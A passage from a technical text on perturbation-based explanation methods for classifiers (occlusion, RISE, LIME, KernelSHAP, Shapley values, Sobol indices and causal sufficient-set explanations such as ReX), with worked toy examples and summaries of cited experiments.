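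Occlusion removes two features together only when one patch covers both. This is why $x_1$ and $x_2$ each scored 0 in the three-feature model, although removing them together lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5. Each score correctly gives the effect of removing one feature, but a reader who adds them up will conclude that removing both leaves the output unchanged.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested explainers on classifiers of book and DVD reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words an explainer should find. One explainer removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. It matched a gradient-based explainer on logistic regression but did substantially worse on decision trees, because removing a single word from a tree's input often doesn't change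 the prediction. LIME removes words in random groups, and on average it found over 90% of the correct words for both kinds of model.

### RISE

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, also removes parts of an image in random groups. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe the procedure for an image of 224 by 224 pixels as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and set each cell to 1 with probability $p = 0.5$ and to 0 otherwise.
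2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, so that the values change gradually between cells.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position. This is the mask.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims some regions and leaves others visible, and run the model.
5. Repeat this $N$ times and calculate a score for each pixel $\lambda$:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\, M_k(\lambda).$$

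Here $M_k$ is the $k$-th mask, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If the masks contained only zeros and ones, the score would estimate the model's average output over the masks that keep the pixel. Interpolated masks also have values in between, so the output for a mask that dims the pixel by half gets half the weight.

The user chooses the grid, the probability $p$ and the number of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They avoided masking individual pixels because scattered small changes can move a classifier's output erratically, and because an image of this size has $2^{50176}$ possible pixel masks. The coarse grid reduces this number to $2^{49}$, not counting the shifts. Because the procedure randomises cells rather than pixels, a pixel shares its score with its neighbours, even if the map looks finely detailed.

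RISE can explain any numerical output of a model. ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. None of the masks used to make this map hid only the black sheep. The finding could be checked by greying out that one animal and running the classifier again.

### Why the raw RISE score is not an effect

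If each feature of the three-feature model is kept independently with probability 0.5, all eight masks are equally likely. The four masks that keep $x_1$ give outputs of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which average 1.25. The averages for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are also 1.25, although no feature can raise this model's output by more than 1.

The raw score is so high because it includes the output that the other features produce. A fourth input with no effect on the model's output would still score 1, the average output over all masks. To measure a feature's effect, the explainer has to subtract from its score the average output over the masks that remove it. For $x_1$, these outputs are 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which average 0.75. The difference is 0.5 for each of the three features and would be 0 for the fourth input.

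Subtracting changes the scores but not their order, provided the explainer runs every mask and keeps every feature with the same probability $p$. The raw score is then the overall average plus $(1 - p)$ times the effect. A heat map that stretches its colours from the lowest score to the highest looks the same with or without the subtraction, so the colours of a raw map don't show whether the brightest region has a large effect or a tiny one. Pihlgren and Främling note a similar equivalence for PDA, which subtracts the average output over the masks that remove the feature from the original output. In the example, PDA gives 0.5 to the ignored feature and 0.75 to every other, so it doesn't measure an average effect either.

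In practice the explainer runs only a sample of the masks, which introduces another error into the raw score. The formula divides by $pN$, the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, rather than the actual number. Suppose a model returns 0.9 whatever the mask. With 50 masks of zeros and ones, a pixel kept by 28 of them scores 1.01, and one kept by 22 scores 0.79. The map would show a pattern even though no pixel has any effect. Dividing by the actual counts and subtracting gives 0 for both. Using thousands of masks also makes this error small, but Petsiuk and colleagues still report background noise in their maps, which they attribute partly to sampling too few of the possible masks.

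In the paper that introduced RISE, the method did better than its competitors on the deletion score, which is the area under the curve of the model's output as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scored. Lower is better, and for ResNet-50 the scores were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for a sliding square. But RISE used 8,000 masks for this network and LIME only 1,000, and the methods also divided the image differently. When Pihlgren and Främling gave the scoring formulas the same 4,000 or 8,000 random masks, RISE and LIME scored almost the same, at 25.6% and 25.8% on their measure of explanation quality, where higher is better.

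### Random masks as an experiment

A medical trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo at random so that the two groups differ on average only in the treatment. Random masking does the same for every feature at once. If a separate coin flip decides whether each feature stays, the masks that keep $x_1$ and the masks that remove it contain, on average, the same mixture of the other features. With $z_{-i}$ for the mask entries of all features except $i$, the difference between the two average outputs is

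$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_i = 0] = \mathbb{E}_{z_{-i}}\bigl[f(z_i = 1, z_{-i}) - f(z_i = 0, z_{-i})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is an average of single-feature effects, each measured with a different subset of the other features present. For $x_1$, these effects are 1, 1, 0 and 0, depending on whether $x_2$ is present. For $x_3$, all four are 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and it is a causal quantity under any model because the explainer sets the masks itself.

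RISE can estimate this average without measuring any single cell's effect. Measuring one would require two masks that differ in exactly one cell, and a sample of 8,000 out of $2^{49}$ possible masks almost certainly contains no such pair. RISE instead removes large random groups of cells, typically about half the picture, and infers the effect of a single cell by comparing many such runs.

The average also depends on how often the masks keep each feature:

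| Probability of keeping each feature | Average effect of $x_1$ (same for $x_2$) | Average effect of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The feature $x_1$ has an effect only when $x_2$ is missing, which happens less often when the masks keep more features. So $x_1$ ranks above $x_3$ if the masks keep few features and below it if they keep many. As the probability of keeping each feature approaches 1, the average effects approach the occlusion scores. As it approaches 0, they approach the effect of adding each feature alone to an empty input, which is 1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.5 for $x_3$.

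Pihlgren and Främling compared these approaches using about 50 runs per image for each. Removing one segment at a time scored 13.3% on their quality measure, keeping one at a time scored 14.9%, and random masks scored 16.0% with the RISE formula. Random groups gave somewhat better rankings, but only occlusion produced effects that a user could check one by one.

The comparison of averages works only if the coin flips are independent. Ribeiro and colleagues instead draw the number of features to keep first, and then choose which ones. Masks that keep $x_3$ then tend to keep more of the other features too, so part of the difference between the averages comes from those features. If the number is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the difference for $x_3$ is 0.83, although adding $x_3$ never changes the output by more than 0.5. A linear regression can correct for this by estimating all the effects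 together, and here it gives 0.5 for each feature.

### LIME

LIME fits such a regression. Its result is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the original one on inputs near the one to explain. The version for text and images works like this:

1. Divide the input into words or superpixels.
2. Draw $N$ random masks and run the model on each masked input.
3. Give each mask $z$ a weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x, z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the masked and the original input, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
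4. Choose at most $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to 0.
5. Fit a linear model on those features by minimising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi(z_k)\Bigl(f(x \text{ under mask } z_k) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{k,i}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The score of feature $i$ is its coefficient $\beta_i$. With all eight masks of the three-feature model, equal weights and no limit on the number of features, the fitted model is

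$$0.25 + 0.5\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2 + 0.5\,z_3 .$$

The coefficients match the average effects, as they must when the masks are balanced and equally weighted. According to Covert and colleagues, several other attribution methods are also special cases of LIME. Integrated gradients gives the same three scores here. More generally, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, a superpixel's LIME coefficient is similar to the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels.

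The fitted model is off by 0.25 on each of the eight masks. It gives 1.75 for the complete input instead of 1.5, and implies that removing $x_1$ from that input would lower the output by 0.5, when removing it has no effect. The runs were real interventions on the original model, but this incorrect effect comes from the fit.

The fit can be much worse while the average effects remain correct. For example, the model $|x_1 - x_2|$ returns 1 if exactly one of the two features is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature raises the output by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present. Both average effects are therefore 0, and LIME returns a constant of 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every mask. From the coefficients alone, neither feature would seem to matter.

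Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that a model may be too nonlinear, even near the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They recommend measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled masks and showing the result to the user. In the three-feature example, the linear model explains 75% of the variance in the output, but it explains none of the variance in $|x_1 - x_2|$. A good fit can't make up for a poor choice of features. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". No selection of superpixels can explain that label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

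### Kernel width, regularisation and sample count

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out what LIME's default version for tables computes when it has many samples. LIME divides each column into four ranges with equal numbers of rows. It "keeps" a feature by drawing a value from the same range as the original, and "removes" it by drawing a value from one of the other ranges. It samples each column independently, even if the columns are strongly correlated in the data. The paper proves that features the model ignores get a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling noise.

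The kernel width $\nu$ determines how quickly a sample's weight falls as more features are changed. In the default kernel, each removed feature multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, which has the same effect on the fit as keeping features more often. The default width is $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, or 1.5 for three. On the eight masks, this width gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.44. Reducing the width to 0.5 lowers that coefficient to 0.12, while the coefficient of $x_3$ stays at 0.5. A narrow kernel therefore brings LIME closer to occlusion and makes it miss redundant features in the same way.

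Garreau and von Luxburg also state that all coefficients go to 0 as the width does, and their experiments show the same. The likely cause is the ridge penalty that LIME adds by default, $\lambda \sum_i \beta_i^2$ with $\lambda = 1$, which pulls the coefficients towards 0 but is left out of the mathematical analysis. The kernel alone can't be the cause, because $x_3$ keeps its coefficient of 0.5 at every width, and they show that the coefficients of any linear model do not depend on the width. With the default width and 5,000 samples, the penalty has almost no effect. With 49 features, each kept half the time, and a width of 1, the weights of 1,000 masks add up to only about 0.02, so the penalty far outweighs the data.

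A coefficient can even change sign as the width varies, as Garreau and von Luxburg observed for a model trained on data about wines. They call this worrying, since a user may see a feature as evidence for or against a prediction depending on a technical setting. Both results may still be correct, because a feature may raise the output when most of the others are present and lower it when most are missing, and each width averages over a different mixture of these cases.

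An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), found that the kernel width could hide a feature even in a linear model. The model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and ignored eight other inputs. At a width of 1, the explanation's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are the same size. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared. That analysis measured distance between the actual values, whereas the default version only counts how many features have left their range. With the default kernel, changing the width cannot hide a feature of a linear model.

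Changing the ranges can still change the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, using evenly spread data and an input near the middle of each column. When they switched from four ranges to five, nearly all the explanation's coefficients fell to about 0. The input was now in the central range, so replacing its values with lower or higher ones changed the output in opposite directions, and the average change was close to 0.

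Limiting the explanation to $K$ features is another form of regularisation. With $K = 2$, LIME has to drop one of the three features in the example, although all three have the same average effect. A feature left out of the explanation may therefore still affect the model's output.

With more samples, the coefficients converge to the values determined by the other settings, but the linear model does not fit any better. Narrow kernels need more samples because they give most masks very little weight. *GLIME* (2023) derives a sufficient number of samples for a given accuracy. This number contains the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, so reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by more than 160,000, though fewer samples may be enough in practice.

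Too few samples can ruin the regression even without a narrow kernel. This probably explains LIME's poor result with 50 random masks in Pihlgren and Främling's tests, since with 400 masks it scored 24.1%, slightly ahead of the RISE formula's 22.9%. LIME has to estimate 50 numbers in these tests, a coefficient for each of the 49 segments and a constant. With only 50 masks it can match every output exactly, so the coefficients are also fitted to all the irregularities that a linear model can't describe.

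### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME's explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies, choosing them so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

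The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right but mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky in the snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

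| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially as 12 had already mentioned it. The explanations were coefficients fitted to runs in which LIME greyed out random groups of superpixels. A direct test would have been to grey out only the snow behind the misclassified husky and see whether the prediction changed.

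Another of their experiments measured a more objective outcome, accuracy. They asked crowd workers with no machine learning expertise to read LIME explanations of the newsgroup classifier and mark words it should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice with new workers. Each round took less than four minutes. After three rounds, with about 200 words deleted, the retrained classifiers were more accurate on a separate collection of websites about Christianity and atheism.

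In both experiments the fault was easy to recognise once someone pointed it out, since anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. Fel reports that in later tests with real users, attribution maps were enough to identify biases in simple settings like these but of little use in complex ones.

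## Scoring features that act together

LIME and RISE scores depend on how often the masks keep each feature, and they can miss an interaction completely, as LIME does with the model $|x_1 - x_2|$. Shapley values, Sobol indices and sufficient sets handle joint effects more explicitly. All three can be computed from the same eight masked outputs of the three-feature model, but they disagree about $x_3$, the only feature that doesn't interact with the others.

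### Shapley values

Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the explainer keeps the features in the set $S$ and replaces the rest. With $D$ for the set of all $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the effect of adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. With three features, it is 1/3 if $S$ is empty, 1/6 if $S$ contains one feature and 1/3 if it contains both of the others. For $x_1$, taking $S$ to be empty, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ in turn gives

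$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 .$$

The calculation for $x_2$ is the same, and $x_3$ adds 0.5 to every set, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). They sum to 1.5, the difference between the outputs for the complete and the empty input.

The Shapley value removes the need to choose how often the masks keep each feature, because it averages over every possible choice. If the masks keep each feature with probability $p$, the average effect of $x_1$ is $1 - p$, which averages to 0.5 over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. Shapley values can differ from the average effects at $p = 0.5$. For a model that returns 1 if at least one of three features is present, the Shapley values are 1/3 each and sum to 1. The average effects at $p = 0.5$ are 1/4 each, because a feature has an effect only when both of the others are missing.

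Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by proving that it gives the only additive scores with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the output for the empty input add up to $f(x)$. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of 0. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, the feature's score doesn't fall. LIME with equal weights violates local accuracy in the three-feature model, since its linear model gives 1.75 instead of $f(x)$ for the complete input.

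Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the explainer drops the penalty on complexity and changes the weights. This version is called KernelSHAP. A mask that keeps $|z|$ of the $d$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)} .$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete input, so in practice the explainer forces the linear model to match those two outputs exactly. For three features, the other six masks each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is $0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 0.5z_3$. This fit is 0.5 too low on the four masks that keep exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and exact on the other four. LIME with equal weights gives the same coefficients but spreads its error evenly over the masks.

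With more features, the weights differ greatly. With 15, a mask that keeps or removes only one feature has 1,716 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. LIME's own kernel gives high weight only to masks close to the complete input.

The replacement values also affect the result. In Janzing and colleagues' two-feature example, the Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ are $(1/2, 0)$ with marginal sampling and $(1/4, 1/4)$ with conditional sampling.

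### Which question a Shapley value answers

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley values don't suit the purposes people propose for them. It advises against using them except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

The rejected applicant can't tell from the missed payment's score of 0.5 how much clearing that payment would lower her risk score. Her risk score would not change if the court order were still on file, and would fall by 1 if it were not.

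The Shapley value can be defended as a way to divide a score among features. It is the only method that gives each feature one number and satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three properties. But this doesn't show that a rejected applicant wants to see her score divided up.

Dividing a total makes more sense for explaining why one output is far from the average, a use that Janzing and colleagues mention. Suppose a simple risk score adds 1 point for a missed payment and 1 point for a new job, and that 10% of applicants have the first and 50% the second. The average score is 0.6. An applicant with a missed payment and a new job scores 2, and her Shapley values with marginal sampling are 0.9 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the job. In an earlier paper, Sundararajan and Najmi regard such unequal values as a fault because the model treats the two fields alike. Janzing and colleagues disagree because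 the feature further from its mean contributes more to the deviation. The unequal values are useful to someone investigating an outlier, but they would mislead an applicant who wants to lower her score, because removing either the missed payment or the new job lowers it by 1.

Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional Shapley values depend on which columns count as features. Suppose a lender's model flags a file only if two fields, A and B, are both "yes". The fields are independent, and each is "yes" in half of the files. For a flagged file, A and B each get 3/8. If the lender adds a column C that is an exact copy of B and includes it in the explanation, the model's outputs stay the same, but A's score rises to 5/12. B and C get 1/6 each, which adds up to less than the 3/8 that B had before.

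This could matter in a discrimination audit. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature with a perfectly correlated, non-sensitive duplicate, where two audits of the same model could report different scores depending on whether they include the duplicate. One proposed remedy averages only over feature orders that put causes before their effects, so a duplicate known to derive from the original gets a score of zero. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows.

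*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also criticizes these scores, by comparing them with logical rules that guarantee a prediction. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such rule with no unnecessary conditions. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a missed payment or a court order, and an applicant has only the missed payment. The missed payment alone guarantees rejection, so the empty court-order field is irrelevant. But if the two fields are independent and each is "yes" half of the time, the Shapley values are 3/8 for the missed payment and −1/8 for the court order.

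The negative score isn't a mistake in itself, because learning that there is no court order, before anyone looks at the missed payment, lowers the chance of rejection from 3/4 to 1/2. The paper also proves that, in more troubling cases, a relevant feature can score 0 while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. It leaves how common such functions are to later research, so the practical risk is hard to judge.

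### Sobol indices

Engineers and economists use Sobol indices to find which inputs of a simulation account for most of the variation in its results. Fel and colleagues adapted the indices to explain predictions by treating the mask as the random input. A feature gets a high score if the model's output varies a lot depending on whether, or how strongly, the mask hides it.

The method separates the output into parts that belong to single features, pairs, triples and so on. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the mask keeps feature $i$ and $-1$ if it removes it. For the three-feature model, the separation is

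$$f = 1 + \tfrac14 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 + \tfrac14 s_3 - \tfrac14 s_1 s_2 .$$

The constant is the average output over all eight masks. The next three terms are the separate effects of the features, and the last is the part of the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that remains after subtracting their separate effects. If the masks keep each feature independently, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Here each of the four non-constant terms contributes 1/16, for a total of 1/4.

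The first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from a feature's own term. The total index also includes every term that the feature shares with others. With $z_{-i}$ for all mask entries except that of feature $i$, the formulas are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid z_{-i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

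| Index | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A gap between a feature's two indices shows that it interacts with another feature. $x_3$ has no gap. The total indices sum to 1.25 because those of $x_1$ and $x_2$ both include the term they share.

For the model $|x_1 - x_2|$, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, so the total indices show an interaction that LIME does not detect. Shapley values do not detect it either, because each feature raises the output by 1 in one order of adding the features and lowers it by 1 in the other, which averages to 0. In Fel and colleagues' example of a cat picture, the ear tufts affect the classifier's output only if an eye is visible.

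They also describe the first-order index as an approximation of occlusion, but the two can differ considerably. Occlusion removes each feature from the complete input, which gives (0, 0, 0.5) for the three-feature model. The first-order index instead averages over random states of the other features.

#### Estimating the indices

A large model has too many masks to run them all. Fel and colleagues use an estimator named after the statistician Jansen, which works as follows:

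1. Draw two matrices of random masks, $A$ and $B$, with $N$ rows each. Every row is a mask and every column is a feature.
2. For each feature $i$, make a copy of $A$ and replace its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. Call this matrix $C^{(i)}$.
3. Run the model on every mask in all of the matrices.
4. With $\hat V$ for the variance of the outputs for $A$, calculate

$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\bigr)^2, \qquad \hat S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(f(B_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\bigr)^2 .$$

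Row $j$ of $A$ and row $j$ of $C^{(i)}$ can differ only in feature $i$, so any difference in output is the effect of changing that one feature. For example, if the row of $A$ is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the row of $B$ is $(0, 1, 1)$, then the row of $C^{(1)}$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the output drops from 1.5 to 0.5. The row of $C^{(2)}$ is $(1, 1, 1)$, which leaves the output at 1.5. The row of $C^{(3)}$ equals the row of $A$, because the rows of $A$ and $B$ both keep $x_3$.

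In the formula for $\hat S_i$, corresponding rows of $B$ and $C^{(i)}$ have the same entry for feature $i$, while their other entries are independent. If the outputs for the two rows are still close, feature $i$ largely determines the output on its own.

The total index summarizes the effects of real single-feature interventions made against many random backgrounds. Its estimator measures these effects directly, whereas RISE has to infer them from masks that differ in many places. However, the estimator needs an extra set of masks for every feature.

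For images, Fel and colleagues divide the picture into an 11 by 11 grid and let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, so a region can be partly faded towards the replacement value. They choose the masks from a sequence that covers the possible masks more evenly than random draws. A word can't be partly faded, so for text they round each entry to 0 or 1, which removes about half of the words.

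The scores depend on how much the masks remove, as RISE and LIME scores do. If the masks keep each feature with probability 0.9, the total index of $x_3$ is 0.69 and that of $x_1$ is 0.28, which reverses their order. Fel and colleagues found that plain occlusion ranked the words in film reviews better than Sobol indices did, until they reduced the number of words removed at a time.

#### Recovering the sign

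Sobol indices are never negative, because they average squared differences. A feature that always lowers the output gets the same index as one that always raises it by the same amount. Fel and colleagues therefore propose a signed variant, which multiplies the total index by the sign of the feature's occlusion score.

This doesn't work well for redundant features. In the three-feature model, the occlusion scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0, so the signed scores are (0, 0, 0.25). Both features again score 0, even though the total index had detected their interaction. Using the sign of the average effect under random masks would avoid the problem here, since that effect is 0.5 for both.

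The signed variant still helped in some tests on photographs with several objects. In such photographs, hiding a dog can strongly affect the score for "cat", although the dog is evidence against a cat. Fel and colleagues measured how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box around the correct object. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the sign raised this share from 87.7% to 89.8% for the network VGG16 but lowered it from 89.6% to 86.7% for ResNet50.

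Even with a sign, the indices don't show whether two features are redundant or have an effect only in combination. Suppose the first part of the loan model were $x_1 x_2$ instead of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, so that the missed payment raised the score only together with the court order. The shared term would become $+\frac14 s_1 s_2$, but none of the indices would change, and the Shapley values would still be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Yet clearing either mark would now lower the applicant's score by 1, whereas in the original model clearing only one leaves it unchanged.

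### Which features caused the decision

Sufficient sets distinguish the two cases. Say the model makes a positive decision when its output is at least 1. In the original model, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone is enough, so the minimal sufficient sets are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. In the version with $x_1 x_2$, the only minimal sufficient set is $\{x_1, x_2\}$. None of these sets includes $x_3$.

Since either of the first two features is enough, it isn't obvious whether $x_1$ caused the decision. The ordinary test of a cause asks whether the outcome would have happened without it, and here it would have, thanks to $x_2$. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causality to deal with such cases. Under Halpern's 2015 version, a set of facts caused an outcome if

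- the facts and the outcome both occurred,
- changing those facts, perhaps while holding certain others at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome, and
- no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The set $\{x_1, x_2\}$ passes because setting both features to 0 lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, while changing only one leaves it at 1.5. Halpern also counts each member of such a set as a cause, so $x_1$ was a cause of the decision even though removing it alone would not have changed the output.

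The degree of responsibility measures how close a feature was to being decisive. It is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other features that must change before this one can change the decision. Removing $x_2$ makes $x_1$ decisive, so $x_1$ has $k = 1$ and responsibility 1/2. The same holds for $x_2$. No change to the other features makes $x_3$ decisive, so its responsibility is 0. In the version with $x_1 x_2$, the responsibilities are 1, 1 and 0.

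### Searching an image for a sufficient set

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to photographs with a program called ReX. The paper describes the classifier as a causal model with two layers. The first layer has a yes-or-no variable for whether each pixel is visible, and the second has a single variable for whether the classifier still gives the original label. Everything inside the network is part of the second layer, so the causal model does not describe the network's internal mechanisms.

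The causal model assumes that the pixels don't affect one another. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but this is because they show the same object. If a person steps in front of a bus, the rest of the bus looks the same in the photograph. Janzing and colleagues rely on a similar distinction between an algorithm's inputs and the objects those inputs describe. Chockler and colleagues warn that the assumption may not hold for some models, such as concept bottleneck models, which first identify concepts in an image and then base their prediction on them.

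They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when a fixed value replaces all the other pixels. Checking whether a set is truly minimal can require trying a huge number of its subsets, and they prove that the problem is intractable in general. ReX therefore looks for an approximate answer:

1. Cut the image into four random rectangles and run the classifier on every combination of them, with the rest replaced.
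2. Calculate each rectangle's responsibility for the label.
3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label and cut each of its rectangles into four, leaving the others in the combination visible.
4. Continue until the rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat the search from 20 random starting partitions, and average the responsibilities at each pixel.
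6. Start from a blank image and add the pixels with the highest responsibility until the label returns.

The final set is sufficient because the last step runs the classifier on it, but it may contain pixels that aren't needed. The search also assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles, which Chockler and colleagues say holds in practice. On a photograph of a bus with a person in front of its middle, the averaged map had a peak on either side of the person. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. The search found four separate explanations for a photograph of starfish, so redundancy like that in the three-feature model also occurs in real images.

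The paper defines responsibility inconsistently. Its formal definition starts from a blank image and divides 1 by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. This gives 1, 1 and 0 for the three-feature model and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the version with $x_1 x_2$. The description of the search instead uses the rule based on $k$, which swaps the two models' scores. The printed pseudocode omits the condition that removing the feature must change the label, and without it $x_3$ would score as highly as the others. The formal definition and the rule based on $k$ can also rank features differently. If $x_1$ is enough alone to produce the label, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are enough only together, the formal definition ranks $x_1$ first, but the rule based on $k$ gives all three 1/2.

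#### How large the explanations are

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other explainers on four sets of photographs. Most explainers only rank pixels, so they applied the last step of ReX to each ranking and measured how much of the image it took to recover the label. The table gives the average share for ImageNet photographs:

| Explainer | ResNet50 | ConvNext | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
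| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX produces the smallest explanations for all three networks on every dataset. Chockler and colleagues put the average size at 3% to 5% of the image, but this fits only ResNet50 and ConvNext. For ViT, a vision transformer, the averages range from 14% to 22% across the datasets. The comparison somewhat favours ReX, because ReX searches for small sufficient sets and the other methods were designed to measure something else.

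KernelSHAP's settings are a more likely reason for its poor result than the one the study suggests, that it may be unsuited to images. All the explainers ran with their default settings. When Pihlgren and Främling gave the SHAP and LIME formulas the same image segments and masks, the two did about equally well.

Results are mixed on whether the explanations lie on the right object. With ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC photographs, on average 64% of a ReX explanation fell inside the object's outline, while no other method exceeded 33%. On the ECSSD dataset, ReX reached 62%, behind Grad-CAM at 67% and LIME at 65%.

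Chockler and colleagues also added black patches to photographs in places where the patches didn't change the label. On average, about 97% of the ReX explanation for ResNet50 lay outside the patches. The patches were small, which probably explains why even KernelSHAP, whose explanations covered two thirds of the image, reached 92%.

### Sets that are necessary as well as sufficient

There may be several sufficient sets, so removing one may leave the label unchanged. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) therefore also look for sets whose removal changes the label. They call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller subset is both. In the three-feature model with a threshold of 1, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is complete. Keeping only those two features gives an output of 1, and removing them leaves 0.5.

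To find a complete set, Kelly and Chockler go through ReX's pixel ranking from the top, adding pixels to a blank image and removing the same pixels from a copy of the original. They stop when the first image has the original label and the second does not. When they removed the complete set from a picture of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 labelled the rest "guenon", another kind of monkey. The removed pixels were mostly around the muzzle, so the network apparently uses the muzzle to tell the two apart.

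They also show that sufficient sets can be fragile. ResNet50 labelled a photograph "ladybug" and gave the same label when shown only a small group of its pixels. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. A sufficient set therefore supports a claim about one input, in which everything else has the replacement value, and doesn't guarantee the label when more of the picture is visible. Kelly and Chockler define a stronger kind of explanation that must hold for every partial mask. If it must hold for every possible input, it is the same as the guaranteed rules that the critics of Shapley values use.

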